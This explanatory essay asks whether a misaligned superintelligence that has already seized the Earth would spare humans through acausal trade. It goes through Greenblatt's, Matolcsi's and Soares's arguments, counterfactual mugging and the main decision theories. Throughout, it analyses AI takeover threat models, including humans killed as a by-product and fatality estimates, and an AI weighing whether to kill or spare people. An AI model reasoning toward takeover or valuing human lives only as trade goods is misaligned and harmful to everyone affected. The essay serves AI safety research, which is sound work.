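# Why a Misaligned AI That Has Already Won Might Still Pay for a Bargain to Spare Humans

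## The bargain and the moment when payment falls due

A superintelligence is an AI that far outstrips people at practically everything, including gaining and keeping power. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Many AI safety researchers fear that a misaligned superintelligence would take control of the Earth and that few people, or none, would survive. Since 2007 a number of writers have suggested a reason for hope that does not depend on the AI being kind. They propose that the AI would spare humans as its side of a bargain with civilizations that did align their AI, and that those civilizations would reward it out of their own resources.

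An AI of this kind would need a reason to spare anyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes what he considers the default outcome. An AI with effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive builds up its industry, and people die as a by-product, perhaps because the oceans boil or because the AI takes the biosphere apart for energy and material. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and he estimates that it would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

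That is still a lot in absolute terms. On the forum where Greenblatt also posted *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter objected that if preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy, the AI loses roughly a hundred billion stars, however many other galaxies it has. An AI that values the last galaxy as much as the first has no reason to give humans one for free, but it might trade one.

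The bargain would be an acausal trade, an exchange between agents who cannot affect each other, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. The buyers live in a human-win world, where humans align their AI and keep control. The seller is the victorious AI of an AI-win world, where a misaligned AI takes over. The buyers can work out how that AI would behave and use resources in their own world on the things it wants. For example, they could turn ten planets into paperclips. An AI that cares about paperclips wherever they are would count these as a gain.

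Writers differ on what the other worlds are. Some mean the branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Others mean distant planets where another species faced the same problem. The term can also just mean ways things might have turned out. A world's weight in the calculation is called its measure if several worlds exist, and is its probability if only one does.

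### The order of events

1. People build ever more capable AI without knowing whether they will manage to align it. Some of them would gladly give up a sliver of a good future in return for the survival of their families in a bad one, and a few say so in public, where a future AI can read it.
2. Alignment succeeds or fails.
3. Where it succeeds, the winners spread into space with the help of an aligned superintelligence. They use it to predict, or to simulate in detail, the misaligned AIs that might have come about instead, and they find out which of these would have spared humans.
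4. The winners reward the AIs that would have done so, with planets or with whatever those AIs value.
5. Where alignment fails, a misaligned AI takes control, gathers good evidence that its victory is secure, and decides whether to let the people on Earth live.

The winners may pay before the AI makes its choice or a million years after it. The order makes no difference, because each side relies on a prediction of the other.

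David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, suggested that humans give the AI ten planets in worlds they win in exchange for one planet in worlds it wins, and admitted that he had made the figure up. Both sides can gain because they value planets differently. Matolcsi would hardly miss ten planets from a universe that humans had won, but he cares a great deal about the one inhabited planet in a world they had lost. An AI whose values are linear in resources, so that twice as many planets are worth twice as much to it, would rather have ten planets somewhere than one here. If, before the outcome is certain, it thinks each kind of world is equally likely, a rule of sparing humans loses it one planet half the time and gains it ten half the time, for an average gain of four and a half planets.

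In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt wrote that sparing people would require the AI to give up the most during the takeover and immediately after it. But the bargain mostly doesn't cover deaths during the takeover itself. Greenblatt thinks a very small motive to keep people alive would do little to restrain an AI that gains by killing on its way to power, and Matolcsi concedes the same about his own scheme.

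### Why paying looks pointless afterwards

When the victorious AI chooses whether to spare humans, it already knows that it has won, and the reward can arrive only in worlds where humans won. Sparing people would delay it and bring it nothing in its own world. Killing them carries no penalty, since nobody in the other worlds can see what it does. The gain of four and a half planets was an average over the case where the AI wins and the case where humans win, and the AI has now ruled out the second.

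How bad this is for the bargain depends partly on whether the other worlds exist. If human-win worlds exist alongside the AI's own, the AI may care about the planets there, though nothing it does now can cause anyone to hand them over. If those worlds are only ways things might have gone, no reward exists anywhere, and the AI would be sparing humans in return for something it could have had but did not get.

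Insurance can pose the same problem. Imagine ten neighbours who agree in January to rebuild any of their houses that burn down during the year, with the bill going in December to those whose houses still stand. In January, each of them is glad to sign. In December, a neighbour with an intact house gets a bill for several thousand pounds, and paying it does nothing for her house. If she had known in January that her house would survive, she would have refused to sign. Ordinary insurers avoid this problem by collecting the premium first. The neighbours also have courts, their reputations and next year's agreement to think about, whereas a victorious AI would have no such reasons to pay.

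Economists would call the agreement good for her ex ante, meaning as judged before the uncertainty resolves, and bad ex post, as judged afterwards. Her prior is the set of probabilities she held before some piece of evidence came in. In January, for example, she might have given her house a one in a hundred chance of burning that year. She updates when she replaces those probabilities with new ones conditional on what she has learned, and by December the chance that her house burned that year is zero. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. One policy is "collect if my house burns, pay if it stands." Another is "collect if it burns, refuse to pay if it stands," which is more profitable if nobody can predict the refusal. In the AI's bargain the winners can predict a refusal, and they reward only an AI whose policy includes sparing humans in the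 worlds where it has nothing left to gain.

Counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in decision theory, is a simplified version of the AI's predicament. You lose a coin toss, and a reliable predictor asks you for money. Had you won, it would have paid you, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after losing.

### Causal, evidential and updateless choice

Whether the AI should keep its side of the bargain depends on what makes a choice rational, which theorists dispute. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects and ignores anything the act merely reveals. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes.

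Voting illustrates the difference. A CDT voter weighs the tiny chance that her ballot decides the election. An EDT voter also considers that people who think as she does will probably act as she does. Her own vote is therefore evidence that thousands of others will vote too, and she counts that as a reason to vote.

CDT and EDT agents, as theorists normally describe them, use the probabilities they hold when they make the choice. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that is best by its prior, and follows that policy even after learning which world it is in. If the neighbour with the intact house reasoned this way, she would ask in December which rule she would have wanted in January, and she would pay. She would still use what she had learned, because the state of her house determines which part of the rule applies, but she would not rank the rules again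 by the new odds.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest version that Matolcsi could find is a message that Rolf Nelson sent in 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes it. Nelson imagined two futures, one with a friendly AI and one with a rogue AI, and made a loud public promise about what he would do in the first. He would have the friendly AI build a copy of the rogue, with the beliefs and observations that the real rogue would have had, and let it run until it thought humanity was at its mercy. If the copy went ahead and destroyed humanity, he would switch it off. If it relented, he would let it finish the calculation that was its only goal. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not tell whether it was the copy.

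Nelson called this deterrence, and it involves little trade. The rogue AI holds back because it might be inside the test, where its own calculation is at stake. In the same thread, other members of the list reworked the proposal into cooperation between friendly and rogue AIs that simulate one another.

Turchin objected that the rogue would have to believe that someone will build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have access to it, and that it will be able to model the rogue. In November 2007, Nelson proposed an "Open Promise" on a blog, by which people would undertake to ask a future AI which promise would have done the most good and then keep it, using no more than a hundred-thousandth of their resources. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), which he later published on the same blog, lists ways to fail, including winners who no longer want to follow through and an AI with linear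 values that would lose more from even a tiny concession than humans would be willing and able to offer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it anthropic capture because it depends on the AI's reasoning about which of many similar observers it is. Turchin explicitly added trade to the idea in a text addressed to the AI itself. The text included a "great universal deal", an acausal bargain among humans, the AI, aliens, the owners of any simulation and the AI's own later versions. He also suggested that an AI could spare a millionth of its resources to behave benevolently.

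Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that decision theory would not save humanity, and Matolcsi wrote his post in reply. Matolcsi's scheme has the winners run simulations so convincing that a young AI could not rule out being in one. He regards this as essentially the same as acausal trade between lucky and unlucky worlds. After discussion in the comments, he said he would now put more weight on describing it as an insurance contract among young civilizations that do not know their own prospects, in which those that succeed rescue the rest. He kept the simulations for AIs that acausal trade alone would not persuade. While the simulations work, they also lessen the puzzle of why an AI that has won would keep the bargain, since an AI that might be in a simulation does not yet know that it has won.

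In September 2025, Greenblatt listed acausal trade among several things that might give an AI a small motive to keep people alive, along with its own slight concern for them and ordinary trade with aliens it meets later. He puts the chance of a motive from any of these sources at perhaps 85%, but does not say how much of that comes from acausal trade. He finds it plausible that almost nobody elsewhere would choose to trade for human survival, but adds that a tiny fraction doing so could be enough. Overall, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive and end in extinction about a quarter of the time, though he calls this estimate low-effort and very speculative. One reader replied that he would give acausal trade with branches where humans win about a 1% chance of making the AI care.

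### What one has to grant

The AI's situation after it wins matters only if the rest of the bargain is sound, so this section assumes for the sake of argument that it is.

The bargain works only if the AI values resources it will never see, as a paperclip maximizer does if it counts paperclips everywhere. An AI that cares only about the branch it lives in has nothing to gain from planets in another branch. Greenblatt himself says it is not obvious that the AI would care about any of these arrangements.

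The reward also has to outweigh what the AI loses by sparing humans, once the AI has allowed for the odds of a human win. Matolcsi bases his figure for this loss on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe, permanently out of reach. Rival aliens expanding towards the AI could increase this loss, so Matolcsi raises the figure to at most one part in a hundred million. He thinks that enough people now alive would together commit a fraction of one part in ten million. Greenblatt, commenting on the post, estimated that the winners would need to offer between a billionth and a ten-millionth of their resources, and much more if they also wanted to change how the AI takes over. Soares doubts that worlds where humans win carry enough weight to secure even a single star.

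Finally, the surviving humans have to predict the AI, including what it wants. Soares objected that one misaligned AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and that the humans would struggle to work out which of them killed their counterparts. Matolcsi answered that they do not need to know, because they can reward a sample of the misaligned AIs that humans might have built. Each kind of AI would then be about as common among the rewarded AIs as among the AIs that won, and could expect its share of the payments.

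Greenblatt also sees a problem on the AI's side. The greatest sacrifices come when the AI is young and not yet good at prediction, so its early conduct may not depend on what the winners do. If both sides know that, no trade takes place. He thinks a well-specified and binding commitment from humanity could be the minimum needed to fix this, and that humans would survive only if aliens or other branches also made similar commitments.

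## Counterfactual mugging and how closely it matches

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a thought experiment about Omega, a stock figure in decision theory. Omega reliably predicts people's choices and, in this story, never lies or misleads. It tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and that it had decided to ask you for $100 on tails. On heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

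Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. You had not heard of the game before the toss, so you could not have committed yourself to paying, for instance by signing a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. You will never meet Omega again. A postscript adds that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in almost all branches of the many-worlds interpretation, so you cannot justify paying by pointing to many copies of you who are collecting $10,000.

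| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when Omega asks | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions, and the puzzle is which one should guide you when Omega asks for the $100.

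One of Nesov's readers argued for paying by imagining that the coin had come up heads instead. Omega tells you that you get nothing because it predicted you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, and so "when [the request] turns up, you'd better bloody well [pay]." Another reader answered that the toss was already over, so giving up $100 now would not improve the chance of getting $10,000.

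A third reader offered a more everyday version. A sweepstakes company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and reaches your house with two tickets left, one of which must win. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel that they owed him the money, and one reader pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. But repaying Bob also preserves the friendship and makes him more likely to do the same again. And unlike Omega, Bob didn't act on condition that you were the kind of person who repays. Omega offers you no friendship and no second round, so the case for paying it rests entirely on the odds.

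Decision theorists disagree about whether to pay. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT recommend refusing and UDT recommends paying.

### The easier case of the hitchhiker

In an older puzzle, someone must also decide whether to pay after the benefit is secure. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined someone whose car breaks down in the desert and who cannot lie convincingly. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* adds a specific price. You are dying of thirst and perfectly selfish, and an equally selfish driver offers you a lift if you can honestly say that you will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine in town. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who has spent his life studying the tiny movements of people's faces. If you would not pay once you got to town, he can tell, and he drives off.

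In town, you are in something like the position of Omega's victim, because you are already safe and paying the $1,000 gains you nothing further. But if Ekman never misreads a face, only people who will pay reach the cash machine, and the refusers die in the desert. As LessWrong's article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains, your way of deciding settles both what you do in town and what your face showed beforehand. A hitchhiker therefore can't save $1,000 by reaching town and then refusing.

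When the coin lands tails, Omega asks everyone for $100, whether or not they would pay. Those who refuse keep their money, so even if Omega predicts perfectly, some people will be better off for refusing in the only world they will ever see. This makes counterfactual mugging a harder case than the hitchhiker's. A defender of paying can tell the hitchhiker that he would have been left in the desert if he were going to refuse, whereas someone who refuses Omega loses out only in the world where the coin landed heads, which did not happen.

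A victorious AI is much closer to the person Omega asks to pay than to Parfit's hitchhiker, because it wins whether or not it would spare humans. It would be in the hitchhiker's position if its makers had read its intentions and switched it on only because they saw that it would spare them. But makers who could read its intentions would seldom launch a misaligned AI.

### Putting the AI in the story

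| Nesov's story | The AI's bargain |
|---|---|
| The coin | The history that settles whether humans align their AI |
| Heads | A human-win world |
| Tails, the losing side | An AI-win world |
| Omega's prediction | The winners' forecast, made with the help of their aligned superintelligence |
| The request for $100 | Leaving the people on Earth alive, at the cost of a planet and some delay |
| The $10,000 | Ten planets, or whatever else the AI values |
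| You, after tails | The victorious AI |

The AI that has taken over the world is in the position of the player who loses the coin toss in counterfactual mugging. It has lost only in the sense that the toss requires it to give something up rather than receive something.

The exchange rate is also worse for the AI. Nesov's reward is a hundred times the payment, and Matolcsi's is ten times. If *p* is the chance of the world where the reward arrives, paying is the better policy when *p* times the reward exceeds (1 − *p*) times the payment. That requires the chance of heads to have been more than 1 in 101 in Nesov's case, and the chance of a human win to have been more than 1 in 11 in Matolcsi's, where the AI gets ten planets for one.

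The AI won't grant a request just because it is small. Part of what the AI would give up to spare humans is sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion fortune, and expects both to refuse.

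The blogger Scott Alexander brought counterfactual mugging and acausal trade together in a 2018 essay for April Fools' Day, when, he noted, one could always claim to be joking. In his version of the mugging, God asks for $5 and would have paid $1 million. Alexander wrote that most people feel no temptation to pay, but anyone designing an AI would want the AI to pay. He also described a trade much like the one discussed here. A superintelligence that wants paperclips spares a small civilization in its universe, and in return a superintelligence in another universe that wants to protect sentient beings makes paperclips out of an uninhabited star.

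Alexander then argued that superintelligences would find it more efficient to merge their values than to settle such trades one by one, so every sane one, in every universe, would join a single pact. He used counterfactual mugging to decide how much say the weaker members would get. A strong member might give them more than their strength could win, because it could have been the weak one. If the members bargain that way, the pact maximizes the total utility of everyone who joins. Alexander identified this pact with the moral law and, half in jest, with God.

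The argument is weakest for an AI that has already won. An agent that does not yet know how strong it will be has good reason to favour the weak. A superintelligence already considering a pact presumably knows its strength, and can trade with its equals and leave the weak out. Alexander wrote only that the strong "might" reason as though they did not know. Whether they should is the same question Nesov raised with counterfactual mugging.

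### Who tells the AI the terms

Omega explains the rules and is assumed to be honest. Nobody explains the rules to the victorious AI, so it has to work out from human writings and its own models that winners in some other world would check on it and reward it. In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Joachim Bartosik saw no good way to tell the AI about the bargain. He expected it to ignore a promise in its training data, which would be mixed in with a lot of nonsense. A message it could not ignore would be a sign that some powerful being was already present in its world, and the AI might then behave well for ordinary reasons rather than because of the bargain.

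This makes paying less reasonable for the AI than for Omega's victim, though if the reward is large, the AI can have some doubt and still have reason to pay. If the odds are even and the reward is ten planets for one, sparing humans breaks even when the AI thinks there is a one in ten chance that anybody would really pay. Doubt would matter more if the AI had to give up more. When a reader of Nesov's post changed Omega's demand from $100 to the murder of fifteen people, another replied that at such stakes you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega.

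### A coin with no agreed odds

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, traces the two 0.5 probabilities in Nesov's sum to Omega's statement that the coin was fair. For the AI, the whole history that led to its victory takes the place of the coin flip, and nobody has told it the odds of that history.

Soares thinks humanity's odds of winning may have been terrible. In a remark that Matolcsi's post quotes, he distinguishes a person's uncertainty about the outcome from the share of quantum branches in which humans win. Someone can reasonably give humanity a 20% chance while thinking that nearly every branch from the present has the same outcome, whichever it is. If humans needed 75 even-odds quantum coincidences to win, they would win in about one branch in 4 × 10²². Soares therefore doubts that the winners could buy even a single star.

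Matolcsi replied that quantum events affect which people get born, so odds that low would mean that nobody's life's work could make much difference. Greenblatt supposed that takeover would be more likely by one in ten billion if Soares had never existed. He argued that a single quantum event some 35 years ago could have prevented Soares's birth, and so could have shifted the odds by far more than one part in 4 × 10²². Soares answered that his figure was for people in the last moments before a takeover, and he agreed that from fifty years back, 75 coincidences would very likely be enough.

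Greenblatt acknowledged that his own figure would still count against the bargain. If humans win in one branch in ten billion, a promise of everything they own is worth a ten-billionth of a universe to the AI, judged before the outcome. Matolcsi's highest figure for what the AI would give up by sparing humans is a hundred times that. Unknown odds could make sparing them more or less reasonable than it would be with a fair coin, but the lower estimates of humans' chances rule it out before the question of updating comes up. Those estimates also bring the AI's situation close to the one in Nesov's postscript, where the coin lands the same way almost everywhere.

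*Even if we lose, we win*, another LessWrong post, argues that the bargain depends on chance having settled the outcome. If everyone chose the same bad plan in nearly every branch, an AI looking back would see that humans never had much hope. The post suggests that alignment researchers could use a quantum random number generator to choose a common plan, so that different branches would try different plans. One reader doubted that this would help much if the AI put the chance of success at around 10⁻²⁵. A coin whose result the AI could calculate raises further problems.

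### Rewarders with motives of their own

Omega has nothing to gain and pays only because the thought experiment says so. The human winners do have something to gain, because they want someone to spare their counterparts in the worlds where humans lose. *Even if we lose, we win* presents the bargain as insurance for both sides. Alice and Bob have $10 each, and a fair coin will give one of them another $10. Both value money logarithmically, so each doubling is worth the same to them, and an even chance of $10 or $20 is worth about as much as a certain $14.14. If they agree that the winner will pay the loser $5, each is certain to end up with $15. By the same reasoning, if alignment had a 10% chance and both humans and the AI had logarithmic values, whichever side won would turn a tenth of what it controlled into a human utopia and the rest into paperclips. The post gives its argument a credence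 of about 50%. An AI with linear values would gain nothing from this kind of insurance, and would want a better rate, as in Matolcsi's offer.

These motives help answer an objection from a reader of Nesov's post. The reader invented No-mega, who is as honest as Omega and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you might meet either of them, paying is the better policy only while the chance of meeting No-mega is below about a third. Defenders of paying answered that you have met Omega and have no reason to expect No-mega. The victorious AI has met neither, so it has to consider who might reward it for killing humans as well as who might reward it for sparing them. Plenty of people would want to reward it for sparing humans, and it is hard to think of anyone with a comparable interest in rewarding it for killing them. On this point the AI has a better reason to pay than someone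 who knew only that strange predictors exist.

Agents with motives can also drive a hard bargain. A comment on *Even if we lose, we win* warns that trade between worlds may turn out to be "dog-eat-dog", with sophisticated superintelligences exploiting simpler ones by committing first to tough terms. An AI that honoured every bargain it would once have accepted could be exploited in this way, so it has a reason for caution that Omega's victim lacks. It must also consider whether humans would pay at all once they had won and were safe.

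### An agent that was not there for the toss

Nesov asks you to judge the deal from your position before the coin toss. You were alive then, and if someone had told you about the game, you would have given heads and tails equal odds. The victorious AI may never have been in that position. Its training may have been part of what determined whether humans or the AI won, and it may not exist in a world where humans win. It can still calculate which policy looks best from some prior, but it may not be able to say that it once wanted to follow that policy.

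How much this matters depends on why you think Omega's victim should pay. If the reason is that your earlier self would have agreed to the deal, paying is less reasonable for the AI, because it has no earlier self to be loyal to. If the reason is that paying is the better policy no matter who judges it, little changes. What the AI can infer from its own existence is a separate question, which affects the prior it should use.

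Because the AI is absent from the human-win world, there is also nobody there to collect on its behalf. This makes no difference to a paperclip maximizer, but an AI that wanted only its own survival would get nothing unless the winners built a copy of it and it cared what happened to the copy.

### Whether the other world exists

In Nesov's postscript, the world in which you get $10,000 has almost no measure. For the AI, it is unclear whether the worlds in which humans won exist. If they do, an AI that values the paperclips made there has a better reason to pay than Omega's victim does. If those worlds are quantum branches, though, the reward can be real and still count for almost nothing, because the branches have only as much measure as the probability that humans would win. If human-win worlds are merely possible, the AI is in the same position as you are in Nesov's postscript.

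Anthony DiGiovanni, another commenter on Matolcsi's post, does not think he should pay in that case. He cares about the real world and is unconvinced by arguments that all possible worlds exist, so acting for the sake of the others would mean pretending to have preferences he lacks. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, found this puzzling. He asked why, if there is one real world and you care only about that one, you would ever want to bind your later self, who knows more about it than you do now. DiGiovanni answered with the hitchhiker. In the desert he would be better off if the driver expected him to pay, and at the cash machine he would be better off not paying, so he saw nothing odd in wanting to bind himself first and wanting to be free of the commitment later.

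## What each decision theory tells an AI that has already won

The AI can adopt a policy of either sparing or killing humans if it wins. Which policy is better, judged by its prior, depends on four quantities.

- *c* is the share of its own universe that the AI gives up by sparing humans, including what it loses through delay.
- *r* is the share of their universe that the winners in a human-win world spend on the AI's goals when they reward it.
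- *a* is how much likelier that reward is if the AI's policy is to spare humans than if its policy is to kill them.
- *p* is the weight that the AI's prior gives to human-win worlds, which leaves 1 − *p* for AI-win worlds.

Assume for now that the AI's values are linear in resources, that it counts what happens in both kinds of world, and that all the universes are the same size.

### The payment condition

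Winners might sometimes, by mistake or out of kindness, reward an AI that would have killed everyone. If the chance of that is *q*, the chance that they reward an AI that would have spared humans is *q* + *a*.

| Policy | Value in human-win worlds (weight *p*) | Value in AI-win worlds (weight 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Spare humans | *r* × (*q* + *a*) | 1 − *c* |
| Kill them | *r* × *q* | 1 |

To compare the policies, multiply each entry by the weight of its column, add along the rows, and subtract the lower total from the upper. The terms in *q* cancel, and sparing humans comes out ahead by *p* × *r* × *a* − (1 − *p*) × *c*. So, as in Nesov's game but with *a* added, it is the better policy when

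*p* × *r* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

or, rearranged, when *p* exceeds the threshold

*p*\* = *c* / (*c* + *r* × *a*).

Because *q* cancels, a reward matters only if it depends on what the AI does. If the winners gave planets to every misaligned AI they could identify, *a* would be zero, and those AIs would have no reason to spare anyone.

Most doubts about the winners reduce *a*. Suppose there is a one in five chance that they would keep the bargain, and that if they did, they would recognise an AI that had spared humans nine times in ten and never reward one that had killed them. Then *a* is 0.18, and the reward is worth 18% of its face value to the AI.

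Soares pointed out that *c* can easily leave out offers from other buyers who may want the same planet. An AI in another lost branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this one turns its last planet into staples. If the planet can go to only one buyer, an AI that spares humans gives up the best rival offer as well as the paperclips it could have made from the planet. Matolcsi thought few rivals would outbid humans for the Earth in particular, since an AI with linear values will not give more than a planet for a planet.

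The condition also applies separately to each step of good behaviour. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi offered ten planets for leaving everyone alive, less in proportion to the number killed, but still two planets for leaving some people permanently alive and free. At even odds and with *a* equal to 1, the AI should sacrifice up to eight more planets to spare everyone than to spare a remnant. But Ord estimates that a year's delay loses three galaxies, or thousands of stars every second. Eight planets would not make up for one second of delay, so a workable offer has to be a share of the winners' universe, as Matolcsi recognised when he considered delay.

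### A worked example

Greenblatt described the offer this way in a comment on Matolcsi's post. The AI can ignore what humans want and keep its entire universe. Or it can use less than one part in 100 million of that universe to keep humans alive and happy, and in return receive, on average, one part in a million of a universe somewhere else. For simplicity, he gave the two universes equal measure, so accepting leaves the AI with slightly more than one universe on average.

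Take *c* as one part in 100 million, *r* as one part in a million, and *a* as 1, so that the reward depends entirely on the AI's policy. The threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. This matches Nesov's case because the reward is again a hundred times the payment. If *p* is 0.5, the average gain from sparing humans is

0.5 × 10⁻⁶ − 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ = 4.95 × 10⁻⁷

or 4.95 parts in ten million of a universe.

If the AI puts *p* = 0 into the same formula once it has won, the first term disappears, and it loses *c*, one part in 100 million, by sparing humans. This loss is only about a fiftieth of the gain it expected at even odds, but no increase in *r* can make up for it.

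The threshold is sensitive to how closely the reward tracks the AI's behaviour. With Greenblatt's other figures unchanged:

| Extra chance of reward from sparing humans (*a*) | Weight that human-win worlds must exceed (*p*\*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 90.9% |

Under this condition, the most the AI would give up is *r* × *a* × *p* / (1 − *p*). Another commenter on Matolcsi's post reached much the same relation from ordinary bargaining. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight with Bob over a chocolate pie, they may settle, with Alice taking nearly all of it and Bob keeping a share about as large as his chance of winning. The commenter could not see why humanity's share should be a billion years of survival rather than a year or an hour.

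Matolcsi estimates that each year of delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the universe. At that rate, with Greenblatt's reward and even odds, the AI would accept up to roughly a hundred years of delay. If human-win worlds had a weight of 1%, it would accept about one year. Even a year may be enough, because most of the delay comes at the start, while the AI is building up its industry.

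Soares's first response to Matolcsi's proposal shows how much depends on *c*. He had skimmed the post and thought the AI was being asked to give up its whole universe, which would make *c* equal to 1. The threshold is then at least 50%, even if the winners read the AI perfectly and give it everything they own. Soares supposed that humans survive in one branch in a billion, so the offer looked hopeless to him. He withdrew the objection when Greenblatt pointed out that the AI would only have to give up one planet.

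He did not withdraw a related point, that the number of times the winners simulate the AI makes no difference because it does not appear in the condition. Matolcsi agreed that an AI maximizing an expected total would be indifferent between a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each and one simulation with a reward of ten million. He preferred the million simulations in case the AI did not reason that way.

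### Why a causal decision theorist refuses

An AI that follows CDT compares the effects of sparing humans with the effects of killing them. It refuses the bargain even if it is sure that human-win worlds exist, values the paperclips there, and believes that the winners can predict it perfectly. It can't affect their prediction, whether they have already made it or will make it later, so it assigns the same probability to a reward whether it spares humans or kills them. The expected reward therefore adds the same amount to both options, and killing is ahead by *c*.

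This is the reasoning of people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. You can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The million is already there or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, but people who take only the closed box tend to leave with $1 million.

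CDT has substantial support among philosophers. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, cites a survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which about 30% favoured taking both boxes, as CDT recommends, and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both. Oesterheld, however, finds the arguments against CDT much more convincing than those for it.

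In the comments on his post, Matolcsi called the other participants "weirdly overconfident" that the first AI to take over would choose updatelessly. He thought there was a decent chance it would follow something like CDT, which he considered very common among humans. Another commenter disagreed, citing the way people naturally respond to threats. If the AI does follow CDT, it needs a causal reason to keep the bargain, such as doubt about whether it is in a simulation. Once it is sure it has really won, CDT gives it no such reason.

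### Choosing as if the outcome were still open

An AI that follows UDT keeps using the *p* from its prior, so the condition applies as derived. On Greenblatt's figures, it spares humans if its prior gave human-win worlds a probability of more than about 1%. Which prior it should use is a large, separate question.

The updateless AI's reason to keep the bargain does not depend on the human-win worlds existing. Matolcsi had assumed that acausal trade requires some kind of multiverse, and that people who reject the multiverse should think about simulations instead. Greenblatt replied that the argument should work without either, provided the AI is "a UDT-ish agent with a reasonable prior". Matolcsi deferred to him. The algebra in the derivation above is the same whether *p* is the measure of a real branch or the probability of something that never happened.

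Functional decision theory (FDT), which Soares helped to develop, gives the same verdict for a different reason. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Here the AI runs the procedure after its victory, and the winners' superintelligence predicts the output. If the output is "spare", the AI loses *c* in the worlds it controls, but the winners also forecast "spare" and reward it in the worlds they control. The AI adds up the results of each possible output over all the worlds in its prior and picks the output with the higher total.

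The sum must include worlds that the AI now knows it is not in. If an FDT agent discarded them first, the forecast would change in a world to which it gave no weight. Soares's account of the theory includes them. He rejects the common explanation that such an agent pays because it once committed to paying. He would pay the driver in Parfit's story, he wrote, because when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. In his view, a competent civilization that had survived would pay to rescue its less fortunate counterparts for a similar reason, since none of the alternatives it imagines is labeled "this branch is the real branch".

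Soares and Greenblatt therefore disagree mostly about numbers. Soares accepted that if humans survive in one part in *X* of reality and spend one part in *Y* of their universe on the AI's goals, the offer is worthwhile to the AI as long as 1/(*X* × *Y*) exceeds the fraction of its universe needed to preserve the humans. This is the payment condition with *a* set to 1 and 1 − *p* rounded up to 1. The rounding makes little difference when *p* is small.

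Greenblatt suggested that evolved life, here or elsewhere, might control 1% of all measure and spend a millionth of its resources on saving others like itself. That comes to one part in 100 million, which is barely enough to spare humans if doing so takes as much as his highest estimate. Soares did not object to the 1%, but he doubted that evolved life would spend a millionth of its resources on strangers. He doubted even more that humanity had a survival rate near 1%, or that the few branches where it survived could provide enough resources to save it in all the others.

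### Whether the winners are real

An EDT agent updates on its victory, as a CDT agent does, but it may still reach a different answer. Yoaav Isaacs and Benjamin Levinstein explain the difference between the theories in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2023). Both theories multiply the value of an act in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state and add up the results, but CDT uses the state's unconditional probability, while EDT uses its probability given the act. Isaacs and Levinstein reason that to find out how well off you would be if you did something, you need only consider the worlds in which you do it.

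For the victorious AI, the result depends on whether human-win worlds exist.

Suppose first that there is only one world, and that a human victory is just something that might have happened. The AI has learned that humans lost, so there are no human winners to reward it. Sparing humans would be excellent evidence that such winners would have rewarded the AI had they existed, but it would gain the AI nothing and lose it *c*, so the AI refuses. Oesterheld reaches the same conclusion about counterfactual mugging. He thinks one should commit to paying as long as one does not know how the coin landed, but that once it has landed tails, the "winning" move is to keep the $100.

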